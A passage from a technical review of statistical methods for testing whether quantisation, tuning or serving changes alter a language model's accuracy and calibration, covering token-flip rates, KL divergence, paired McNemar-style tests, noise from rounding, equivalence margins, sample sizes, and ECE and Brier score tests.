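Felicio also registered predictions before running two further tests. The first used Python programs written by eight of the original models. The ratio of token flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, although the registered range of 0.76 to 1.29 was so wide that the prediction was unlikely to fail. The square-root relation also held. But three more detailed predictions about KL did badly. The prediction that all kinds of perturbation would stay within 5.5% of a single curve for each model failed for all eight, with deviations of up to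 43%. The other two, about how to convert KL, failed for four and five models respectively.

The second test used three new models, four text collections and quantised models in the form people run them. The ratio stayed within the main study's range for 37 of 38 of these quantised models. The median ratio on code was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Mistral-Nemo's ratios also varied too much on code and on Wikipedia text. When Felicio used one text to predict token flips on another, predictions from total variation had a median error of 15.6% for Mistral-Nemo, above the registered limit of 10%, and just under 10% for the other two models. Predictions from KL had much larger errors, from 34% to 53% across the three models. Ten of the 12 runs in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, produced unusable numbers, so the ratio is untested in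 that format.

### Better, worse or differently calibrated

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) separate the number of answer flips from their direction. If $D$ of $N$ answers flip and a fraction $f$ of those flips are improvements, then

$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} + \frac{D\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

An answer flips when the original model gets a question right and the modified model gets it wrong, or the reverse. If 100 of 1,000 answers flip, accuracy stays the same when 50 of the flips are improvements and falls by two percentage points when 40 are. One study compared 28 quantised versions of a Qwen3.6 model and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model. Across all versions, those with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to have lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 for the two models. Among versions close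 to the original, the correlations were only 0.00 and −0.24. In that group, a higher KL divergence went with more flips but had little relation to whether they were improvements.

That comparison is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues defined "close" by a KL cutoff below which the correlation was not significant. But they found nearly the same result when they instead selected the versions that kept at least 99% of the original score. Scores that similar differ partly by chance, so the versions would be hard to rank with any measure. KL is still useful for rejecting badly damaged versions.

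Felicio reports a more extreme case. Two pruning methods gave Gemma 3 4B the same KL divergence from its baseline on GSM8K and nearly the same token-flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Distance also doesn't show whether calibration has improved or worsened. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to one of two answers on each question in a set, and that answer is correct 60% of the time. One modification lowers the model's confidence to 60%, and another raises it to 80%. The total variation distance from the baseline is 0.10 in both cases and the model's top answers stay the same, but the calibration error falls from 0.10 to zero in the first case and rises to 0.20 in the second.

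A small distance between the models can rule out a large change in confidence. If confidence is the probability of the most probable answer token, average confidence cannot change by more than the average total variation distance at the answer positions. An average distance of 0.005 would limit the change to half a percentage point. This limit doesn't hold if the evaluator rescales the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 100%.

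### Why tuning is expected to produce a large distance

Any distance from the baseline is an error in a quantised model, which is supposed to reproduce the original, whereas instruction tuning and RLHF are meant to change what the model writes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the 7B chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The two models agreed at 77.7% of positions, a token-flip rate of about 22%. The largest shifts were mostly in words that set the style, such as "Thank" and "However", and the distance shrank as the answer went on. Much of the distance therefore reflects a change in style, which is weak evidence about accuracy or calibration.

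The ratio of 1.05 may not apply to tuned models either. Felicio did not test fine-tuning, and RLHF can sharpen probabilities without changing their order. In the earlier example, RLHF raised an answer from 60% to 92%, which gives a total variation of 0.32 but no token flip.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually moves a model less than supervised tuning does. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised tuning changed about 21% of the base model's token choices (the token-flip rate), and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed fewer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that KL divergence from the base model was consistently lower after reinforcement learning than after supervised tuning.

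A model's accuracy can change a great deal even when its token distributions barely change at most positions. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studied a 32B model whose distributions after RLVR were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions. The RLVR model solved about 25% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 8% for the base model. When the base model chose about 5% of the tokens, or 29 per response, accuracy fell back to 8%.

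*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte for fine-tuning, 0.44 for 8-bit quantisation and 0.49 for 4-bit. These figures seem to contradict the idea that tuning moves a model further than quantisation, but the paper estimated KL from the likelihoods of whole passages of general text, where a change in conversational style would hardly show. Its 8-bit and 4-bit figures are also almost equal, whereas in Felicio's study plain rounding to 4 bits produced about a hundred times the KL of rounding to 8 bits. The two kinds of KL figure are therefore not comparable.

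These measures are best suited to changes that should preserve a model's behaviour, such as quantisation or new serving software. For a model that is both tuned and quantised, the baseline should be the tuned model at 16 bits. The distance from the base model would mostly reflect the tuning and could hide serious damage from the quantisation.

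## Testing whether accuracy has changed

Two equally good models rarely get the same score on a benchmark. A paired test compares them question by question and, with enough questions, can distinguish a real drop of less than one percentage point from chance. Tuning usually changes more answers than quantisation does, so testing a tuned model takes more questions. Tuning may also improve accuracy, so the test needs to be two-sided. Showing that accuracy has stayed the same requires a different test.

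### Losses and gains

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, set out a paired test for models that someone has modified to run faster or more cheaply. One of their cases is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an 8-bit attention cache (KV-FP8). They gave the original and the modified version the same 25,282 questions from six benchmarks and counted four outcomes:

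| | Original wrong | Original right |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache wrong | $a$ = 13,512 | $b$ = 1,241 |
| 8-bit cache right | $c$ = 1,042 | $d$ = 9,487 |

The original's accuracy is $(b+d)/N$, or 42.43%, and the modified model's is $(c+d)/N$, or 41.65%. Because $d$ cancels, the drop is $(b-c)/N$, or 0.79 points. It depends only on the $b$ losses and $c$ gains, which together make up the 9.03% of answers that flipped.

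If the 8-bit cache does no harm, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact one-sided test calculates the chance of getting at least $b$ losses in $b+c$ tosses:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}$$

With 10 flips, the chance of 8 or more losses is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, and the chance of 9 or more is 1.1%. With 2,283 flips, the chance of 1,241 or more losses is 0.0017%. By the usual convention, a result is significant if this chance, the p-value, is below 5%.

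For large counts, a good approximation is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{199}{47.8} \approx 4.2$$

where $z$ is the size of the drop in standard errors. A one-sided test at 5% requires a $z$ of at least 1.645.

The models agree on 91% of the questions, so an unusually hard set of questions would lower both scores together. Wrongly treating the scores as independent raises the standard error of the drop from 0.19 to 0.44 points and lowers $z$ to about 1.8. The drop would then still be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, with a p-value of 3.7%, but not in a two-sided test.

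The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced the original version of this test in 1947. His statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, is the square of $z$, so it treats losses and gains alike. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites a 1998 comparison in which Dietterich preferred McNemar's test to a test of two independent proportions.

### The noise floor

Some answers flip even when the model is unmodified. Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified 8B model twice with the same command, always taking the most probable token, and 1.3% of its answers flipped, with 163 losses and 168 gains. When they changed the serving program, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU, 2.4% to 2.8% flipped. Accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points, and none of the differences was significant.

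Nearly all the flips in the plain rerun were in MATH, where the model writes out a solution. There, 6.56% of the answers flipped, while no answers flipped on the 19,741 multiple-choice questions. On a different type of GPU, however, about 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers flipped. A single noise floor for a whole set of benchmarks can therefore be misleading.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, the 16-bit format that most models use. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and when 1 is added, the sum rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added.

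The order of such additions depends partly on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. Other people's requests can therefore change the answer a user gets. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who consider this varying load the main reason public model services give inconsistent answers.

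Such rounding differences can change which of two tokens is more probable when the margin between them is small. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. This is more likely to happen somewhere in a reasoning model's long answer.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, with two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They always took the most probable token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points:

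| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point swing is partly due to AIME 2024 having only 30 problems, so each answer that changes between right and wrong moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH-500, the reasoning models varied only slightly more than the others.

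Computing in 32 bits nearly removes the variation but doubles memory use and running time. SGLang, a serving program, has a deterministic mode that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, so reruns give the same results. This mode doesn't remove the rounding errors that quantisation adds.

An evaluator doesn't need to subtract the noise floor before running the paired test, because random flips add about equally to losses and gains. They make a real drop harder to detect but don't create a false one. They also make the flip rate an unreliable sign of lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested a rule, loosely based on Dutta and colleagues' work, that flags any model with at least 5% answer flips. The rule would flag an 8-bit (FP8) version of Llama 3.1 8B that flipped 8.7% of its answers, although its 1,095 losses were balanced by 1,106 gains, and would miss a W8A8 version of Llama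 3.3 70B that flipped only 4.2%, even though losses outnumbered gains by 485 to 362.

### Combining several benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results of several benchmarks into one p-value.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks as if they were one large set. It is the most sensitive test when the damage is spread evenly. Large benchmarks dominate the result, and MMLU-Pro alone supplies nearly half of the 25,282 questions.

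The max-drop test calculates $z$ for each benchmark and takes the largest. The largest of six values is often high by chance, so the test simulates coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times and counts how often the largest simulated $z$ is at least as high as the observed one. It works best when accuracy has dropped on only one benchmark.

Fisher's method combines the separate p-values $p_1, \dots, p_T$ of $T$ benchmarks into

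$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

and compares $X$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2T$ degrees of freedom. Two benchmarks with p-values of 0.10 give a combined value of 0.056. In simulations, this method's sensitivity was usually between those of the other two.

These are some of the results:

| Model and format | Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
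| Llama 3.1 8B, W8A16 | 577 | 549 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, W8A8 | 946 | 941 | −0.02 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KV-FP8 | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, W4A16 | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, W8A8 | 485 | 362 | −0.61 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, KV-FP8 | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
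| Mistral Small 3.1, W4A16 | 1,454 | 1,235 | −0.87 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

The researchers flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. They acknowledge that this could flag up to 15% of harmless modifications, although the rate was lower in their simulations. They could keep false alarms to at most 5% overall by lowering the threshold for each p-value to 5%/3, or about 1.67%.

This correction undermines one of the paper's main claims, that the method can detect a drop of 0.3 points with confidence. That claim rests on the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, whose lowest p-value is 2.5%. This would be significant if the researchers had chosen the pooled test in advance, but it isn't after correcting for three tests. The W8A8 version of the same model has a drop of 0.61 points, which is still clearly significant after the correction and shows that 8-bit formats can reduce accuracy.

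The W8A16 version of the 8B model, by contrast, passes the stricter threshold on two of the tests, which the paper doesn't discuss. The cause is GPQA, where the model had 17 losses and 4 gains. This could be real damage to one skill. But the researchers tested 13 quantised or pruned versions, and even if all 13 were harmless, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance of at least one max-drop p-value this low. Repeating the comparison on new questions of the same kind would help show whether the damage is real.

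### Finding the cause of a drop

A significant drop may come from the software running the model rather than the model itself. Kübler and colleagues' 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original, with 9,383 losses and only 1,380 gains. Its score for following instructions fell from 89% to 13%. The 4-bit versions of two smaller models had lost less than two points. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same file in a different program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM, the program they had used to run it. After a collapse like this, it is worth trying the model in other software before blaming quantisation.

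The scoring rule can also change measured accuracy substantially. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used two standard rules for extracting the final number to score the same GSM8K answers from one unmodified model. Accuracy was 56.6% with one rule and 23.2% with the stricter one, which rejected many correct answers because they contained a dollar sign.

A result for one quantised file may not hold for other files made with the same method. GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text to quantise a model. Singh quantised four models with each method, using five random draws of that text and giving both methods the same samples in each draw. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the draw. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, GPTQ was 4.7 points worse than AWQ with one draw and 1.8 points better with another. With 14,042 questions and about 18%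 of answers flipping, the standard error is under 0.4 points, so a paired test would find both differences highly significant, in opposite directions. The test accounts for random variation in the choice of questions, but not for variation caused by the choice of sample text. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, because a different random seed produces a different model.

### How many questions a test needs

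Each question contributes 1 to the drop if it is a loss, −1 if it is a gain and 0 otherwise. When the drop is small, the variance of these values is approximately the flip rate $f$, so the standard error of the drop over $N$ questions is $\sqrt{f/N}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at 5%, the true drop $\delta$ has to be 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, standard errors. Squaring this gives

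$$N \approx \frac{6.2\, f}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 1-point drop when 10% of answers flip therefore takes 6.2 × 0.10/0.01², or about 6,200 questions. Detecting a drop half that size at the same flip rate takes four times as many. For the 70B model, whose flip rate was 4.2%, detecting a true drop of 0.3 points would take about 29,000 questions, more than the 20,282 that Kübler and colleagues used.

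The flip rate depends on the answer format. With the 8-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B flipped 7.3% of its answers to MMLU-Pro when it chose among options, but 15.5% when it wrote out its answer. Detecting a drop of the same size would take about twice as many questions with written answers.

An evaluator can save time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half of the benchmark but kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights. The method only suits modifications that act like random noise. It doesn't suit tuning, which can teach the model to answer a question it always got wrong or make it forget the answer to one it always got right. Accuracy on the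 shortened set also can't be compared with published scores.

Rerunning the same questions is not a substitute for adding new ones. Suppose 13 answers change from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of 13%. Counting ten identical reruns as new questions would raise these counts to 130 and 70 and lower the p-value to below 0.01%, without adding any information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's score on each question over the repeats and take the difference between the models. They then randomly reverse the signs of these differences many times and count how often the average drop is at least as large as the observed one. This permutation test also works for scores other than right or wrong.

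In one experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered each question 24 times. An 8-bit cache lowered accuracy by 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Cutting the model's context from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered accuracy by 7 points, with the smallest p-value the statistical test could give.

### Why tuned models need a two-sided test

A one-sided test for losses can't detect an improvement. This is reasonable for quantisation, but tuning can raise or lower accuracy, so it needs a two-sided test, which detects an excess of either gains or losses. The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller one-sided value. For the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, the pooled p-value would rise from 2.5% to just over 5%. The evaluator has to choose between the two tests before seeing the results, because picking the side with the smaller p-value afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

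Tuning also tends to flip more answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counted the answers that went from right to wrong (losses) and from wrong to right (gains) after instruction tuning, then subtracted the number estimated to be due to guessing. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, the paper's formula attributes losses on (0.30/3) × 0.30, or 3%, of questions to guessing, and gains on another 3%. After this correction, losses were between 6.7% and 10.8% of all questions for four Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

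An overall score can be misleading because gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. Tuning Qwen2.5 7B caused losses on 5.4% of common-sense questions and gains on 17.5%, but on two tasks about sports and films, it caused losses on 16.5% and gains on 5.2%. An evaluator of a tuned model should therefore test each benchmark separately instead of pooling them, and correct for the number of tests.

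Some of these flips have causes other than changed knowledge, because Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and gave example questions to the base models but not the tuned ones. Even so, a flip rate of 20% or more is plausible after tuning. A two-sided test replaces the factor of 6.2 with (1.96 + 0.842)², or about 7.8. Detecting a 1-point change with 20% flips then takes about 15,700 questions, two and a half times as many as detecting a 1-point drop in the earlier example.

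### Showing that accuracy has not changed

A non-significant result doesn't show that the models are equally accurate, because the test may have had too few questions to detect a difference. Kübler and colleagues' FP8 version of Llama 3.3 70B had 346 losses and 306 gains, a drop of 0.20 points with a pooled p-value of 6.3%. The 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.01 points to a drop of 0.40. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a larger drop than the one reported for the 8-bit cache.

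Equivalence testing checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin $m$ the evaluator chose beforehand. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one of which must reject a drop of $m$ or more and the other a gain of $m$ or more. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. The FP8 model passes with a margin of 0.5 points but not with 0.3.

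A difference can be statistically significant and still be within the equivalence margin. With the 8-bit cache, the 8B model's drop in accuracy has a 90% interval from 0.48 to 1.10 points, so the model is worse than the original but equivalent to it within two points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports that four models did significantly better in one language than in the other, by up to 4.8 points, but that these differences were within the chosen margin of 10. Such a wide margin would be of little use for quantisation, where losses are usually much smaller.

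To calculate how many questions an equivalence test needs, Singh uses the same factor of 6.2 as for detecting a drop. However, both one-sided tests have to succeed, so that many questions give only about a 60% chance of showing equivalence when the models are equally accurate. An 80% chance requires a factor of (1.645 + 1.282)², or about 8.6. For MMLU, where Singh found a typical flip rate of 14%, a margin of two points therefore requires about 3,000 questions instead of the 2,164 in his table. The test needs more if the models' true accuracies differ slightly.

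For a change or margin of one point, the three kinds of test need approximately these numbers of questions:

| Flip rate | Detect a drop (one-sided) | Detect a change (two-sided) | Show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 3,900 | 4,300 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 7,800 | 8,600 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 15,700 | 17,100 |
| 30% | 18,500 | 23,500 | 25,700 |

Many published comparisons are too small to show whether accuracy has changed. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on a single task or subject. About 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points.

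Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the question-by-question results that others would need to run a paired test. Of the 11 evaluations described in enough detail to check, 10 had more than enough questions for a margin of two points, even with the larger factor. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions and would have needed about 2,800. Most of these developers could have run a proper equivalence test just by stating a margin in advance and counting the losses and gains in answers they already had.

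## Testing whether calibration has changed

Chance can only raise the ECE of a well-calibrated model, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, which can't be negative. The size of this effect differs between models, so subtracting one ECE from another doesn't remove it. Accuracy and the Brier score are ordinary averages over questions, which chance raises as often as it lowers. This makes the Brier score much easier to test than ECE, but it responds to accuracy as well as calibration, so an evaluator needs more than one measure.

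### Why a calibrated model has an ECE above zero

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidence near 0.7, spread evenly over ten groups. Each group of 100 should contain 70 right answers, but the actual share varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 0.046. The average size of such a deviation, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations. With $N$ answers in $B$ groups at confidence $p$, the ECE produced by chance is therefore

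$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{chance}} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{N}}$$

This is 0.037 for 1,000 answers and 0.012 for 10,000.

Chance adds less to the ECE of a badly calibrated model. Once the real gap in a group is large, noise shrinks it about as often as it widens it. If the model is overconfident by the same amount in every group, the average measured values are:

| True ECE | Measured, 1,000 answers | Measured, 10,000 answers |
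|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

With 1,000 answers, a modification that raised the true ECE from 0 to 0.03 would raise the measured ECE by only 0.008. The measured ECE can also change when calibration has not. The chance ECE is 0.017 at 95% confidence, so if a model remained perfectly calibrated while its confidence and accuracy both rose from 70% to 95%, its measured ECE would be expected to fall by 0.020.

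*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the overestimate can differ between models and proposes subtracting an estimate of it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the steps. The evaluator treats each group's observed accuracy as the centre of a normal distribution, draws new accuracies from it many times, and subtracts the average increase in ECE from the measured ECE. This removes only part of the bias. In the example with 1,000 answers, it would lower the average ECE from 0.037 to about 0.021.

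A simulation gives the chance level of ECE for any model, meaning the average ECE the model would show if it were perfectly calibrated. The evaluator keeps the model's confidences but marks each answer right or wrong at random, with the probability of "right" equal to the model's confidence in that answer. The evaluator then computes ECE and averages it over many repeats.

### The choice of groups

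Splitting the answers into more groups adds noise to the ECE. With 1,000 answers at confidence 0.7, the ECE expected from chance alone is 0.026 with five groups and 0.052 with twenty. But fewer, wider groups can hide real errors. Suppose half the answers in a group have confidence 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.78 and are right 68% of the time. Every confidence is off by 0.10, but the group's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its gap is zero.

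Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured these effects in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) by simulating image classifiers with known true calibration error. The best number of groups grew with the sample size, and groups with equal numbers of answers gave less biased results than groups of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues also proposed choosing the number automatically, by adding groups as long as accuracy keeps rising from each group to the next. This method worked better for miscalibrated models, while subtracting the estimated bias worked better for calibrated ones.

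Quantisation often shifts confidences only slightly, but even small shifts can also change ECE by moving answers across a group edge. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 0.800 and 80 are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Quantisation moves half of them to 0.799 and half to 0.801, on either side of an edge. If 38 of the lower 50 and 42 of the upper 50 are right, both groups have a gap of 0.039, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.039 even though no confidence moved by more than 0.001.

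*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures calibration error without dividing answers into confidence groups. At each confidence level, it averages outcome minus confidence over all answers, giving the most weight to those with similar confidence. It then averages the absolute results. The smoothing width, $\sigma$, is the value at which the smoothed error equals $\sigma$, so nobody has to choose it. This makes two models harder to compare, because the worse-calibrated one gets more smoothing. A fixed width avoids this problem, and Nakkiran and colleagues used 0.05 for every model. Smoothing doesn't remove the effect of chance. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend ordinary groups when a model uses only a few confidence values, such as stated percentages in multiples of ten.

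### A confidence interval for one model

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, remove the bias by working with squared gaps. Let $u_i$ be the outcome of answer $i$ minus its confidence. Squaring a group's average gap includes each $u_i$ multiplied by itself, which is never negative and so inflates the result. Their estimator keeps only the products of different answers:

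$$T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_b \frac{1}{n_b - 1} \sum_{i \neq j \text{ in } b} u_i u_j$$

If 65 of 100 answers at confidence 0.7 are right, the values of $u_i$ add up to −5 and their squares add up to 23. The products $u_i u_j$ for different answers $i$ and $j$ add up to (−5)² − 23 = 2, so the estimated squared gap is 2/(99 × 100), or 0.0002. Its square root is 0.014, compared with an unadjusted gap of 0.05. With 66 right, the estimate is negative and counts as zero.

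How the estimated calibration error varies from sample to sample depends on whether the model is calibrated. The confidence interval allows for both cases, but bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test questions, do not. In simulations with 100 data points, when the calibration error was small, bootstrap intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

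Sun and colleagues tested four chat models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, using the confidence the models stated. Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B had ordinary ECEs of 0.139, 0.090 and 0.072, but none of the three was significantly miscalibrated. With so few questions, this is weak evidence that they were calibrated. The method also treats each model separately, so comparing two models' intervals loses the advantage of asking both the same questions.

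### Two paired tests

A paired bootstrap uses that advantage. It has four steps:

1. For each question, record both models' confidences and whether each answer was right.
2. Draw $N$ questions at random with replacement, keeping the two models' results for each question together.
3. Compute both ECEs on the drawn questions, with the same rule for forming groups, and take the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the change is significant at the 5% level.

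The paired bootstrap measures the variation well but not the bias, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. For the calibrated model with 1,000 answers, the resampled ECEs would average 0.052. The method is therefore most reliable when both models are clearly miscalibrated or the test set is large. If the two models' simulated chance levels differ by about as much as their measured ECEs do, a significant result is weak evidence that calibration has changed.

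The paired Brier test needs no groups. For each question, the evaluator computes

$$d_i = (c_i' - z_i')^2 - (c_i - z_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ and $z_i$ are the baseline's confidence and outcome, and $c_i'$ and $z_i'$ are the modified model's. The average of $d_i$ is the change in the Brier score. Dividing it by $s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$, gives the change in standard errors. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant in a two-sided test.

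Suppose a modification raises every confidence from 0.7 to 0.8 and changes no answers, and 70% of the answers are right. The Brier score improves by 0.05 on each right answer and worsens by 0.15 on each wrong one, for an average worsening of 0.01. The standard deviation of these per-question changes is 0.092, so with 1,000 questions the average change is 3.4 standard errors from zero. The change is harder to detect if some answers also flip between right and wrong, because each flip at confidence 0.8 changes a question's score by 0.6, which increases the standard deviation.

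Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used both kinds of test to check whether moving answers between the model's turn and the user's changed calibration. They found a significant change in ECE in 15 of 18 combinations of model and method using the paired bootstrap, and a significant change in Brier scores in all 18 using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of increases and decreases. It can miss a change in the average, so a test on the average itself is safer. In the example with 1,000 questions, the Wilcoxon p-value is above 0.5 because the 700 small improvements and the 300 larger losses have nearly equal rank totals.

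A similar test shows the direction of the change. It replaces the squared errors with confidence minus outcome to estimate the change in average overconfidence. This estimate also needs no groups and has no bias, but it misses changes that cancel out, such as more overconfidence on hard questions and less on easy ones.

### Splitting the Brier score

A worse Brier score doesn't show whether calibration got worse. If all answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

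$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. The discrimination term is large when confident answers are right much more often than less confident ones. The difficulty term depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%.

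The model in the first section gave 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 48 were right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 24 were right. The table compares it with three variations:

| Case | Accuracy | ECE | Calibration | Discrimination | Difficulty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.202 | 0.198 |
| Six more confident answers right | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.172 | 0.150 |
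| Accuracy 10 points lower in both groups | 62% | 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.236 | 0.254 |
| Confidence of 0.9 raised to 0.99 | 72% | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.202 | 0.214 |

The second and third cases have the same confidences as the original, but because accuracy changed, ECE falls to zero in the second and rises to 0.16 in the third. The third and fourth cases have similar calibration terms, but accuracy fell in the third, while confidence rose in the fourth. A quantised model that has lost accuracy can resemble the third case, and a model sharpened by RLHF can resemble the fourth, so an evaluator should report the changes in average confidence and accuracy alongside the split.

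The calibration term is also too high in small samples, and *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) proposes a correction. With only 100 answers, chance would account for about 0.004 of the original model's 0.006.

### The rescaling test

Rescaling with a single temperature can undo the effect of RLHF on confidence if training sharpened all the probabilities in the same way. To test whether a modification had this kind of effect, the evaluator fits one temperature for the baseline and another for the modified model on half of the questions, choosing the values that give the lowest log loss, and measures each model's calibration error on the other half. The evaluator then swaps the halves and averages the results, so that all the questions are used. If the modified model's error falls to the rescaled baseline's level, the modification mostly changed the overall scale of confidence. If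 a larger error remains, the modification changed confidence differently for different kinds of question.

In the worked example, the best temperature for scaling the log-odds of each confidence is about 1.55. It correctly lowers 0.90 to 0.80, but it also lowers 0.60, which was already correct, to 0.56. ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.017 and can't reach zero, because only one group was overconfident.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use this idea to measure calibration error. For a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, such as the Brier score, the calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would reduce the loss. They fit a flexible recalibration on part of the data and measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. An imperfect recalibration reduces the loss by less than the best one would, so the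 estimate is too low on average.

The test used tabular classifiers and simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the absolute calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for held-out versions. However, a held-out estimate can miss much of a small error. The default held-out version typically recovered 84% of the absolute error but only 37% of the squared error.

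### A fine-tuning study without a significant difference

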